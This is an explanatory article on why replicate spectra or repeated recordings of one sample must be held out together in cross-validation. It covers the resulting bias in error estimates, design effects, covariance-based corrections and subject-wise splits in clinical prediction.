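# Replicate measurements in cross-validation: how they leak across folds, and why whole samples must be held out together

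## Cross-validation, replicate measurements and the independent unit

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical model will predict new cases. The analyst hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions on the hidden part, then repeats this for each of the other parts. The method assumes that the rows of the data table are independent. Many tables break that assumption because several rows come from the same specimen or patient, as when a laboratory measures one specimen several times or a clinic cuts one patient's recording into many short pieces.

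On an online forum for near-infrared spectroscopy, Malik (2013) asked how to handle 90 spectra, three from each of 30 samples. He wanted to know whether he could simply put two thirds of the spectra in a training set and one third in a test set, or whether the three replicates of a sample needed separate treatment. He also asked whether ten-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation would be enough, or whether a hundred random splits would be better. Another member, Leonardo Ciaccheri, passed on his teacher's advice to keep all spectra of a sample in the same set. He explained that if a sample is contaminated, the contamination affects all its spectra, so splitting them between sets makes the estimated error too low. The advice was sound, and contamination is only one of the reasons for it.

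A record is one row of the data, here a single spectrum. A sample is the physical specimen, person or object being measured. Malik had 90 records of 30 samples.

### From a spectrum to a prediction

A near-infrared (NIR) instrument shines light just beyond the visible red onto a material and measures how much is reflected at each of a hundred or more wavelengths. A calibration is a regression model that uses these measurements, called a spectrum, to estimate a quantity such as the protein content of a grain or the amount of drug in a tablet. To fit one, the chemist needs samples whose content is already known from a slower reference method, usually wet chemistry.

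Such data sets tend to have more wavelengths than samples. *Comparison of Gaussian process regression, partial least squares, random forest* (2025), a calibration study of paracetamol tablets, has 58 samples and 128 wavelengths, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Partial least squares (PLS) avoids this problem by compressing the spectrum into a few weighted sums of wavelengths, called components, and regressing the content on those. It chooses the weights so that the components vary together with the content as strongly as possible, and it builds each new component from what the earlier ones left over. The analyst must choose how many components to keep, because too few miss real signal and too many fit noise. Analysts usually make this choice by cross-validation, as Mevik, Wehrens and Liland note in *Introduction to the pls Package*, their guide to widely used PLS software.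 Williams, Dardenne and Flinn (2017) write in *Tutorial* that, in their experience, most successful calibrations need no more than six to eight components.

### Prediction error and its estimate

The prediction error of a model is its average loss on new cases. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the usual formal version: the data points are independent draws from one distribution, and the error is the expected loss on one further independent draw from the same distribution. For a quantity such as protein content the loss is normally the squared difference between the true value y and the prediction ŷ. Averaging over n test records and taking the root gives the root mean squared error:

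RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Taking the square root puts the error in the same units as the predicted quantity, so an RMSE of 0.3 for protein percentage means predictions are typically off by about 0.3 percentage points.

Computed on the training data, this figure flatters the model, which has already adapted to those values. In k-fold cross-validation the analyst therefore deals the n records at random into k folds of equal size. For each fold in turn, the model is fitted afresh to the other k − 1 folds and then predicts the fold left out. At the end every record has one prediction from a model that had no access to it, and the cross-validated error is the average loss over all of them:

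CV error = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ*)

Here L is the loss and ŷᵢ* is the prediction for record i from the model fitted without the fold that contains i. With squared loss, the square root of this average is the cross-validated RMSE. If we ignored which spectrum belongs to which sample, ten-fold cross-validation of Malik's table would train on 81 records and test on the other nine each time. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the largest possible k, k = n, so it would fit the model 90 times, each time training on 89 records and testing on the remaining one.

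The guide by Mevik and colleagues illustrates the calculation with gasoline data. They fit PLS models to 50 gasoline spectra of 401 wavelengths each to predict octane number, and check the models with leave-one-out cross-validation. Predicting the average octane number for every sample gives an RMSE of 1.545. One component reduces it to 1.357 and two components to 0.297. Adding more components helps little, with the error reaching its minimum of 0.232 at eight and rising to 0.267 by ten. They choose two components, and on ten held-out samples this model has an RMSE of 0.244, reasonably close to the cross-validated 0.297.

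For linear regression fitted by least squares, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validation estimate tracks the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical training sets from the same population better than it tracks the error of the one model in hand. Their set-up assumes that the data are independent draws, and that assumption matters more here.

### Why leave-one-out has a good name

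Models generally improve with more training data. Cross-validation trains each model on only part of the available data, so it tends to overestimate the error of the final model, which is trained on all of it (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). The size of this pessimistic bias depends on how many cases each fit leaves out.

For least squares with p normally distributed predictors, n independent samples, no intercept and noise variance σ², the expected squared prediction error is σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With 30 samples and 10 predictors, the full model's error is 1.53σ². Leave-one-out trains on 29 samples and gives 1.56σ², about 2% too high. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 24 samples and gives 1.77σ², 16% too high. Training on half the data gives 3.5σ², more than twice the full model's error. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025)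 also concludes that the bias shrinks as the training set approaches the full data, and that a slightly larger training set helps most when the number of predictors is close to the number of cases. Spectroscopists often have about as many predictors as samples.

Simulations agree with the algebra. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports that bias is generally smallest for leave-one-out, although one set of experiments found ten-fold nearly as good throughout. For PLS itself, the standard comparison is *Mean squared error of prediction (MSEP) estimates for principal component regression* by Mevik and Cederkvist (2004), who used simulations built on real data to judge six estimators of the squared error by bias, variance and overall accuracy. Three were forms of cross-validation: leave-one-out, plain k-fold, and k-fold with a correction for the smaller training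 sets. The other three used the bootstrap, which refits the model to data sets drawn with replacement from the original. They found leave-one-out and one of the bootstrap variants, the 0.632 estimate, preferable when computing time allows, with corrected five- or ten-fold as the faster substitute.

Williams and colleagues recommend leave-one-out for sets of up to 150 samples, so a chemist with 30 samples has good support for using it. However, they describe leaving out one sample at a time, and Malik's table has three rows for each sample. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make the same distinction for medical data, where leaving out one row and leaving out one person are the same only if each person contributes a single row. Leaving out one of the 90 spectra at a time always keeps the other two spectra of the tested sample in the training data, which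 makes the estimate too optimistic.

### Why a sample has several records

Researchers take replicate measurements because materials are uneven and one scan covers only a small patch. *Application of a Handheld Near-Infrared Spectrometer to Predict Gelatinized Starch* scanned bagged dog food with a handheld instrument from one centimetre above the surface. It took ten scans per sample of whole kibble and five per sample of ground kibble, because the random arrangement of the pieces can distort a single reading. *Development and validation of near-infrared spectroscopy for the prediction of forage quality*, a study of ryegrass, used triplicate measurements to enlarge the scanned surface.

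Replicates also show how repeatable the method is. When jhonattan.baez (2016), in *Prediction of protein in soybean meal*, mentioned on a spectroscopy forum that he had measured every sample three times, Dave Hopkins called this "a wonderful idea" for that reason. Hopkins's method is to take the standard deviation of the replicates within each sample, square it, average the squares over the samples and take the square root. The result depends on what the operator repeated. Rescanning the same filled cup shows only instrument noise, while emptying and repacking the cup adds variation from packing, so Williams and colleagues want reports to state the number of repacks separately from rescans.

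Biologists distinguish between technical and biological replicates. *Replication* (Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) defines technical replicates as repeated measurements of the same sample, which show the noise of the equipment and the protocol. Biological replicates are measurements of biologically distinct samples, which show how much the population varies. The classification depends on the question being studied. Cells from one mouse are distinct biological units to someone studying cells, but repeated measurements of one animal to someone comparing mice. Malik's three spectra per sample are technical replicates under any interpretation. Williams and colleagues would not call them replication, a word they reserve for separate samples taken at different times and ideally from different sources.

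The reference value also links replicates. Wet chemistry is slow, so a laboratory often analyses a sample once and copies the result into every row for that sample. A table like Malik's then has 90 spectra but only 30 distinct values of y, and any error in analysing a sample appears in all three of its rows.

Many laboratories average the replicates before modelling. The dog food study did this, the paracetamol study averaged ten scans per sample, and *At-Line Monitoring of the Extraction Process of Rosmarini Folium*, on rosemary extracts, averaged three spectra into one. Each row of the data is then one sample, so leave-one-out cross-validation holds out a whole sample at a time.

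Other studies treat each replicate as a separate row. Gruska, Kunicka-Styczyńska and Molska (2025), in *Application of Fourier Transform Near-Infrared Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Quantitative Analysis*, studied milk of lime, a suspension that sugar factories use to purify juice. They measured 18 types in five replicates each, described the resulting 90 spectra as ninety samples, and randomly assigned 72 to calibration and 18 to validation. With such a split, about 999 in 1,000 validation spectra would have at least one replicate of the same type in the calibration set. The sucrose values came from the weighed ingredients, so all replicates of a type share the same value. Even so, the PLS model for sucrose explained only about a fifth of the variance in the validation set. Having replicates in both sets makes the test easier, but it cannot help a model predict sucrose if the spectra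 lack the necessary signal.

### How much information 90 records hold

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the records of one group are. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients*, define it as a share of variance:

ICC = b / (b + w)

where b is the variance between groups and w the variance within them. It is also the correlation between two records of the same group. An ICC of 0 means that group membership carries no information about the value, and an ICC of 1 means that all records of a group are identical. To estimate it from data with m records per group, they take the mean squares from a one-way analysis of variance and compute (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (m − 1) × MS_within).

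Suppose that the absorbance at some wavelength in Malik's table has a total variance of 1, with 0.9 of it between samples and 0.1 between scans of the same sample. The ICC is 0.9, a plausible value for a decent instrument and a varied set of samples. Now average the absorbance over all 90 records. The part of the variance that lies between samples averages out over only 30 samples, while the scan noise averages out over 90 scans, so the variance of the mean is 0.9/30 + 0.1/90 = 0.0311. Ninety independent records would have given 1/90 = 0.0111. The ratio of the two is 2.8, and this is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups inflates the variance of an average:

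design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8

Dividing 90 by 2.8 gives 32. For the purpose of an average, the 90 spectra are worth about as much as 32 independent ones, barely more than the number of samples. Scanning each sample ten times instead of three changes almost nothing:

| ICC | Design effect, 3 scans per sample | Worth of 90 records | Design effect, 10 scans per sample | Worth of 300 records |
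|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 32 | 9.1 | 33 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Blainey and colleagues found the same ceiling in a simulation of gene expression in mice that kept the total at 48 measurements. Measurements from 48 different animals are equivalent to 48 independent values. Four cells from each of 12 animals are equivalent to about 25, and 48 cells from a single animal to about two. Baygin and colleagues give an example from brain recordings, in which 600 short stretches of signal come from 30 people and have a correlation of 0.6 within each person. The design effect is 12.4, so the 600 rows are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

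Large groups greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is slight. In the Malaysian clinics that Lee and colleagues studied, systolic blood pressure among diabetes patients had an ICC of 0.08. With 168 patients per clinic, the design effect is above 14, so 6,712 patients give about as much information about the average blood pressure as 470 independent ones.

Each variable in a table has its own ICC. A reference value copied to all three records of a sample, for example, has an ICC of exactly 1. For an average cross-validated error, the relevant correlation is between the prediction errors of records from the same sample, which few studies report. Baygin and colleagues therefore advise using the number of people, rather than a corrected row count, as the main measure of sample size for claims about new people.

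The usual standard error of a cross-validated error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n, which assumes that all n losses are independent. If the losses in Malik's table had an ICC of 0.9, that standard error would be too small by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. It can also be too small when the records are independent, because the folds share most of their training data. In a simulation with 90 independent observations and 1,000 predictors, Bates and colleagues found that the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times wider. Both corrections widen the interval but don't change the error estimate at its centre, which is also biased when the training data include two spectra of the tested sample.

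## How a replicate in the training data lowers the measured error

The size of the bias depends on how often a tested record has another replicate of its sample in the training data, and on how much that replicate helps the model. Malik's table of 30 samples with three records each is enough to calculate both.

### How often the training data contain a replicate

Under leave-one-out, the training data always contain both other replicates of the tested record, and under random ten-fold cross-validation they almost always contain at least one. Each fold has nine records, so the tested record shares its fold with eight of the other 89. The training data contain no replicate only if both remaining replicates are among those eight. The probability of this is (8/89) × (7/88), or 0.7%, so 99.3% of tested records have at least one replicate in the training data. If a random third of the records is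 held out instead, the test set has 30 records and the probability of having no replicate in training rises to (29/89) × (28/88), or 10%. About 90% of test records still have at least one.

Malik also asked about repeating the random split 100 times. On average, only three of the 30 test records in each split have no replicate in training, so averaging over 100 splits reduces the variation in the error estimate but not its bias. Scanning each sample more often makes the bias worse. With ten scans per sample and the same two-thirds split, only about one test record in 27,000 would have no replicate in training.

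Some software assigns records to folds by their position in the table, so the result depends on how the chemist sorted the rows. If the three replicates of each sample are in adjacent rows, making a fold from every tenth row always separates them, while blocks of nine adjacent rows happen to keep every sample whole. Eigenvector's *Using Cross-Validation*, a manual for chemometrics software that offers both schemes, calls it the "replicate sample trap" when replicates of one sample are in both the training and the test data. It generally recommends leave-one-out only for small data sets, and advises against it even for those if the rows are in blocks of replicates.

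### What the replicate is worth

Suppose the laboratory analysed every replicate separately, so that each of the 90 records has its own measured content y. A simple model for these values is

y = μ + b + e

where μ is the overall mean, b is the sample's own deviation from it, and e is the further deviation of the single replicate. All three replicates of a sample share the same b. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use this model, with measured predictors added, as their basic example of correlated records. Let b have variance 9 and e variance 1, and let μ be known. The total variance is then 10 and the ICC is 0.9.

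Now suppose that nothing in the spectra predicts content from one sample to another, but each sample has a recognisable fingerprint. A model that recognises the sample can predict the tested record from the other two replicates, in four steps:

1. The average ȳ of the two replicates equals μ + b plus the average of two independent e's. Its variance is 9 + 1/2 = 9.5.
2. Since 9 of that 9.5 comes from b, the best linear prediction keeps 9/9.5, or 94.7%, of the average's distance from μ: ŷ = μ + 0.947 × (ȳ − μ). If μ is 40 and the two replicates read 44 and 46, the prediction is 44.7.
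3. Some uncertainty about b remains, because two noisy readings do not determine it exactly. Its variance is 9 − 9²/9.5 = 9/19, or 0.47.
4. The tested record also has its own e, which no other replicate can predict. This adds 1, for a mean squared error of 1 + 9/19 = 1.47.

The RMSE is 1.21. The apparent R², the share of variance the predictions explain, is 1 − 1.47/10 = 0.85. Many chemists would consider this a good calibration.

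For a new sample, the training data contain no replicates, so the model has no information about b and predicts μ. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) describes this as the customary treatment of an unseen entity, in which the predictor sets the entity's individual effect to zero. The error is then b + e, with a mean squared error of 10, an RMSE of 3.16 and an R² of 0. The true RMSE is 2.6 times the leave-one-out RMSE.

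A tested record with only one replicate in training has an expected squared error of 1 + 9/10 = 1.9, and one with none has an error of 10. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives the expected result of each scheme:

| Scheme | Both replicates in training | At least one in training | Mean squared error | RMSE | Apparent R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 100% | 1.47 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
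| Random ten-fold | 83% | 99.3% | 1.61 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| Random five-fold | 65% | 97% | 1.90 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Random two-thirds/one-third split | 45% | 90% | 2.55 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| Whole samples held out | 0% | 0% | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |

Of these schemes, leave-one-out underestimates the error the most, but switching to another random scheme brings the measured error only slightly closer to the true error. Even the two-thirds split gives an R² of 0.75 for a model that cannot predict new samples at all.

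This case is extreme, because a real calibration usually finds some signal that carries across samples. Suppose such signal in the spectra accounts for 8 of the 9 units of variance in b, leaving 1 unit that can be predicted only from replicates. The error for a new sample is then 1 + 1 = 2, and the leave-one-out error is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. The calibration is useful, but its reported R² is 0.87 when the true one is 0.80.

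Rabinowicz and Rosset's general criterion applies to both versions. Cross-validation is biased when the training folds contain more information about the held-out record than they would about the future record of interest. Rabinowicz and Rosset derive the size of the bias from the covariances involved.

### One reference value for all replicates

When a laboratory copies one reference value to all rows of a sample, a model that matches a held-out row to any of its replicates in the training data can predict that row's value exactly.

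A nearest-neighbour model, which needs no fitting, compares the tested spectrum with every training spectrum and returns the y of the most similar one. If replicates resemble each other more than they resemble other samples, the most similar spectrum under leave-one-out is always a replicate with the same y, so the error is zero and the R² is 1. For a new sample, the same model returns the value of some other sample. If spectral similarity is unrelated to content, its expected squared error is the variance of the difference between two unrelated samples. With a variance of 9 between samples, this is 18, twice the squared error of always predicting the mean.

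In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) explain the leak with a simple extreme case where all records in a group have the same predictors and outcome. A random split then puts the same observation in both the training and test sets. They add that nobody would collect such data record by record, but that the same mechanism applies when the records are only similar.

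Medical data come close to this limit, because every recording of a patient has the same diagnosis. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tested how well a classifier can score by recognising people alone. They took smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, at least 100 per person, and shuffled the diagnoses between people. Each person kept a single label across all recordings, but the labels were now unrelated to the disease. They then split the recordings at random, trained a random forest, and scored it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "patient" recording ranks above a randomly chosen "control" recording. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but over 1,000 repeats of the whole procedure the scores centred on 0.95.

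The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the original result gave no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's disease. But in the same test on finger-tapping data from 22 people, the classifier scored clearly better with the true diagnoses than with most shuffled ones, which means it had learned some disease signal as well as the participants' identities.

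Such person-specific patterns can last for months. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) analysed electrical brain recordings of 15 people, each taken in four sessions over 199 days. Differences between people accounted for substantially more of the variance in the spectral features than drift between sessions did, and people remained recognisable from one session to another. Recording replicates on different days therefore does not prevent the leak.

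### The two conditions for leakage

A replicate in the training data makes the measured error too low only if the replicates share something that helps predict y and that a new sample will lack, and the model can learn it.

The first condition fails when the ICC of y is 0. If the total variance stays at 10 but all of it is in e, b is always zero. The average of the other two replicates then does not help predict the tested record, and the weight in step 2 is 0/(0 + 5) = 0. The best prediction is μ, with a squared error of 10, whether or not the training data contain replicates. For any ICC, the apparent R² of the recognising model under leave-one-out is 2 × ICC² / (1 + ICC), which gives 0.85 at an ICC of 0.9, 0.33 at 0.5 and 0 at 0. Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction for cross-validation is also zero when the records are uncorrelated.

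Taking μ as known avoids a separate complication that arises when the model has to estimate the mean. Removing a record with a high y lowers the average y of the remaining records, here by 1/89 of that record's distance from the overall mean. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that the training mean and the held-out value are therefore perfectly negatively correlated across folds. A model can use this correlation to predict held-out values even when every sample has only one record.

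Researchers disagree about how often the ICC is near zero in practice. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017) argues that analysts should test for dependence within subjects instead of assuming it, and reports real data with practically no serial correlation. Testing is sensible, but the test has to compare the variation between samples with the variation within them, because a test for serial correlation would miss the dependence that matters here. In the worked example, the replicates of a sample scatter independently around μ + b, so a check within one sample would find no pattern from one replicate to the next, even though the ICC is 0.9.

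The second condition can fail even when the replicates share a great deal. Hornung and colleagues simulated outcomes with a separate random effect for each group, so the first condition held. When all five predictors varied freely within groups, the model could not identify which group a record came from. Record-wise and grouped cross-validation then gave nearly the same error, with a slight difference for 10 groups and no notable difference for 50. When they made one predictor constant within each group, as family income is within a household, the record-wise error was considerably lower than the grouped error in many settings.

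In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) simulated eight radio recordings for each of two classes of drone and cut each recording into 50 segments that all had its label. One of the 20 features separated the classes, and he varied the size of a recording-specific offset in the other 19. With no offset, a random forest scored 0.628 when he split the segments at random and 0.617 when he held out whole recordings. With an offset of twice the noise level, the scores were 0.995 and 0.515. Segments from the same recording shared a label in both cases, but the model could use this only when the offset identified the recording.

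### How added components help a model recognise samples

A nearest-neighbour model can recognise samples from the start, whereas a PLS model gains this ability gradually as components are added. Later components fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, which includes part of each sample's b. If a sample's spectrum has an unusual feature, such as the contamination that Ciaccheri warned about, a later component can give weight to it and reduce the error for all three replicates, including the one left out.

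Ordinary least squares shows the effect in numbers. Return to the example with variances 9 and 1, and suppose that each sample has a set of random features that are identical in its three replicates and unrelated to content. Fitting y to a growing number of these features gives the following average squared errors:

| Fingerprint features in the model | Leave-one-out error | Error on a new sample |
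|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 55 |

Each added feature lets the model match the samples' individual values a little more closely. With 30 features it can match all 30 samples exactly. Its leave-one-out prediction for a measurement is then the average of the same sample's other two replicates, with an error of 1.5, almost as low as the ideal recognising model's 1.47. The features are noise for a new sample, so the true error keeps rising as they are added.

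PLS components use up this freedom faster than fixed features do, because PLS constructs them to vary with y. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010) measures degrees of freedom by how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the observed ones. For least squares with fixed features, this equals the number of fitted coefficients. On an ozone data set with 12 predictors, PLS used at least 4 degrees of freedom with one component and more than 10 with three, whereas counting the components and the intercept gives 2 and 4. PLS tends to use fewer degrees of freedom when the predictors are strongly correlated, as neighbouring wavelengths are, so a component of a spectral model probably adds less freedom than one in the ozone model. Even so, the estimate exceeded the simple count on all three data sets that Krämer and Sugiyama examined, one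 of which had 700 highly correlated predictors.

An experiment by Guo, Bocklitz and colleagues, in *Common Mistakes in Cross-Validating Classification Models*, supports the link to leakage. They classified three cell types from Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. With nine technical replicates of each type, they compared random folds with folds that each held out a whole replicate. Random folds clearly overstated the accuracy when the spectra were compressed with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the cell types. The overstatement was negligible with principal component analysis, which doesn't use them. *Errors and Mistakes to Avoid when Analyzing Raman Spectra* (Ryabchykov, Schie and colleagues, 2022) cites this study for a model whose accuracy appeared to be nearly 100% but was actually 60%.

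### Why the usual check for overfitting misses the leak

Overfitting and leakage both involve patterns that do not hold in the population, but *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the patterns also hold in the test data. An overfitted model has captured patterns found only in the data used to build it, so it does worse on the test data. In leakage, the patterns hold in both sets of data, so the test score stays high.

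Chemists normally detect overfitting by plotting the training error and the cross-validated error against the number of components. According to the Eigenvector manual, the training error should always fall as components are added, but the cross-validated error can start to rise, which is a sign that the model has begun to fit noise. In the table of fingerprint features, the leave-one-out error never rises, even though the model fits noise from the first feature onwards, because the held-out replicate contains the same noise.

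Comparing the training error with the cross-validated error does not reveal the problem either. In the original example, the recognising model has an RMSE of 0.82 on its training records, because it can also use the record it is predicting, and 1.21 in leave-one-out cross-validation. A chemist would see the usual modest gap and conclude that the model generalises reasonably well, but its RMSE on new samples is 3.16.

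## Which future measurement the error estimate is about

The leave-one-out RMSE of 1.21 is far too low for a new sample, but it is about right for one more scan of a sample already in the table. When the recognising model is trained on all 90 records, which include three replicates of every sample, its expected squared error for a fourth replicate is 1 + 9/28 = 1.32, an RMSE of 1.15. The leave-one-out estimate is slightly too high because each round leaves only two replicates of the tested sample for training. A split can be judged right or wrong only after the analyst has named the target, meaning the future case whose prediction error the analyst wants to know.

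Targets form a hierarchy. Imagine a wearable device that estimates blood pressure from a pulse signal. In suitable units, let blood pressure have a variance of 2 between clinics, 6 between patients of one clinic, 3 between days for one patient and 1 between records of one day. Suppose the signal carries no general information about blood pressure but lets the model recognise the clinic, the patient and the day, and that there are enough records to learn the level of each. The error then consists of whatever variance is new to the model:

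| Future record | What it shares with the training data | Records to leave out together | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patient, known day | Clinic, patient and day | None, single records will do | 1 |
| Known patient, new day | Clinic and patient | All records of one patient's day | 4 |
| New patient, known clinic | Clinic | All records of a patient | 10 |
| New clinic | Nothing | All records of a clinic | 12 |

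Record-wise cross-validation gives an error of about 1 whichever row applies. For a chemist, the corresponding targets are another scan of a known sample, a new sample, a new day and a new laboratory. No split of data from a single laboratory can estimate the error for a new laboratory, because the data contain no variation between laboratories.

### The condition for an unbiased estimate

Rabinowicz and Rosset prove the general rule that cross-validation is unbiased if a held-out record and the records that train the model in that round have the same joint distribution as a future record and its training records. This holds because the expected loss is an average over that joint distribution, so equal distributions give equal averages. The theorem does not account for the small effect of training on fewer records.

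This condition does not require the records to be independent. Rabinowicz and Rosset object to the common belief that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation. As an example of that belief, they cite a review of ecological data by Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017), who warn that ignoring temporal, spatial or group structure causes "serious underestimation of predictive error". The warning is correct only for some kinds of future measurement.

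When the condition fails and the loss is squared error, the expected shortfall is a difference of two covariances:

true error − expected CV error = 2 × [ Cov(ŷᵢ*, yᵢ) − Cov(ŷ_new, y_new) ]

The first covariance measures how closely the cross-validated predictions follow the held-out outcomes, and the second measures the same for future predictions and outcomes. Both hold the predictors fixed, so they include only what the model gains from correlated outcomes. The second covariance is zero for a new sample, because its deviation b is independent of all the others.

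Whether the error estimate is biased depends on the data and the target, and the choice of algorithm only changes the size of the bias. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that the estimate can be biased even for generalised least squares, which fits a single relation between predictors and outcome and never uses a group's own deviation to predict. The bias arises because the deviations of the training groups still affect the fitted coefficients.

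### A correction for linear predictors

Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Ordinary least squares, ridge regression and Gaussian process regression all work this way. The cross-validated predictions can then be written as ŷ* = Hy, and the bias becomes

w = (2/n) × E[ tr(H × Cov(y, y)) − n × h_new × Cov(y_train, y_new) ]

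Row i of H holds the weights that produce the prediction for record i. Its diagonal is zero, because a held-out record contributes nothing to its own prediction. The trace, tr, adds up every weight multiplied by the covariance of the two records it connects, and h_new holds the weights for the future record. Adding w to the ordinary estimate gives the corrected one:

CV_c = CV + w

The simplest model for Malik's table ignores the spectra and predicts each record by the average of the other 89. Two of those 89 are replicates of the tested record, each with a weight of 1/89 and a covariance of 9 with it, so the weighted covariance is 2 × 9/89 = 0.20. The second term is zero for a new sample, so the correction is twice the weighted covariance, or 0.40. Adding it to the leave-one-out error of 9.91 gives 10.31, which is exactly the error for a new sample. The leave-one-out error is therefore slightly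 too low even for a model that cannot use the spectra to match replicates.

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the correction on simulated data with eight clusters of 50 records, each divided into five subclusters. The true error for a record from a new cluster was 60.00. CV_c averaged about 60.1, whether they supplied the variances or estimated them from the data, while ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error. Single estimates still had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so an estimate from one data set may be far too high or too low. They also corrected for an intermediate target, a record from a new subcluster of a known cluster, by counting only the covariance that such a record would lack.

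On real data, they predicted how much a shop's customers would spend on Black Friday. They trained on all transactions of 100 random customers and tested on 900 others, repeating this 50 times. CV_c was closer to the test error than ordinary cross-validation for all three models they compared. It also selected the best model, which used only the product category, while ordinary cross-validation did not. In a second test, on Californian house values, ordinary cross-validation understated the error most for the smaller models. The bias can therefore favour models that are too simple as well as ones that are too complex.

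### Classification and neural networks

Yuval and Rosset extended the result to any loss of the form L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ) × y + L₃(y). Squared error has this form, and so does every loss for a yes-or-no outcome. The bias is again a difference of two covariances, each now between L₂(ŷ) and y. For the plain error rate, L₂(ŷ) is 2ŷ − 1.

Suppose half the people in a study are patients, and a nearest-neighbour classifier matches every held-out recording to another recording of the same person. Its cross-validated error is zero. Since ŷ always equals y, their covariance is 0.25, the variance of a fifty-fifty outcome, and L₂ doubles it to 0.5. The corrected error rate is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. The AUC is not an average loss over records, so the true-positive and false-positive rates are corrected at each threshold and the area is recomputed.

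These covariances rarely have a closed form, so Yuval and Rosset estimate them by simulation. They fit a model that includes the variance of the group effects, use it to draw artificial outcomes for the existing predictors, refit, and measure how the predictions vary with the artificial held-out outcomes. Refitting a large neural network hundreds of times takes too much computation. One shortcut is to start each refit from the weights already found and stop early, and another is to refit only the last layer. Yuval and Rosset expect both shortcuts to correct too little, because the predictions cannot adapt to the artificial outcomes as much as they would with full retraining.

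They tried the last-layer version on a network that detects smiles in celebrity photographs, training on about 2,000 images of 100 people and testing on 900 other people. Over 200 random draws, the correction removed most of the gap between the cross-validated error and the true error. The early-stopping version, tried on New York rental listings, worked well for the error rate but less well for cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

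### Why the correction is unsafe for replicate spectra

Both papers assume that the predictors of different records are independent draws from one distribution. Replicate spectra violate this assumption, because a held-out spectrum has near-copies in the training data and the spectrum of a new sample has none. The correction allows for correlated outcomes but takes no account of the copies. Applying the formula to the examples with variances 9 and 1 shows what can happen:

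| Model | Leave-one-out error | CV_c | True error on a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other 89 records | 9.91 | 10.31 | 10.31 |
| Nearest neighbour, one reference value per sample | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Recognising model | 1.47 | 18.5 | 10 |
| Least squares on 24 fingerprint features | 4.6 | 17.8 | 55 |

The correction is exact for the first two models, which give the same weights to training records whether or not the tested sample is among them. It is too large for the recognising model, because the formula assumes that a new spectrum would also have a close match and that the model would copy the value of an unrelated sample. In fact, the model finds no match and predicts the mean. For least squares the correction is much too small, because the model has already fitted the features of the held-out replicate but not those of a new sample.

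Milder violations seem to do less damage. In Rabinowicz and Rosset's simulation, seven of the predictors shared half their variance within a cluster, and CV_c was still nearly unbiased. But their model was a regression with only nine coefficients, which limits how well it can memorise clusters. A flexible model fitted to spectra with hundreds of wavelengths is a much less favourable case. PLS adds another obstacle because it uses y to build its components, so its predictions are not linear in y. Only the simulation method is then available, and it relies on the same assumption about the predictors. Yuval and Rosset leave changes in the distribution of the predictors to future work.

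Leaving out whole samples avoids the difficulty. If the laboratory drew its samples independently, a held-out sample is related to the training samples exactly as a future one will be, in both spectra and content. The theorem's condition then holds without anyone having to estimate a covariance. Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise this approach partly because it can be biased when groups differ greatly in size, but that criticism doesn't apply to Malik's table, where every sample has three records.

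### The dispute over clinical prediction

When medical researchers debated the same choice in 2017, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the split should imitate the intended use. A model that diagnoses new people needs a subject-wise split, which keeps all of a person's records on one side. A model that predicts the future state of a known patient needs a split by time, and a model meant for other hospitals needs a split by site.

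Their main demonstration used smartphone recordings of 30 people performing six activities, such as walking and sitting. Each of the 10,299 records summarised 2.56 seconds of movement. With record-wise folds, a random forest misclassified about 2% of records, even when the data came from only two people. With subject-wise folds, the error was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. The 27% error is partly due to training the model on only one person. The fairest comparison is 7% against 2%, because with 30 folds the subject-wise model also trains on nearly all the data.

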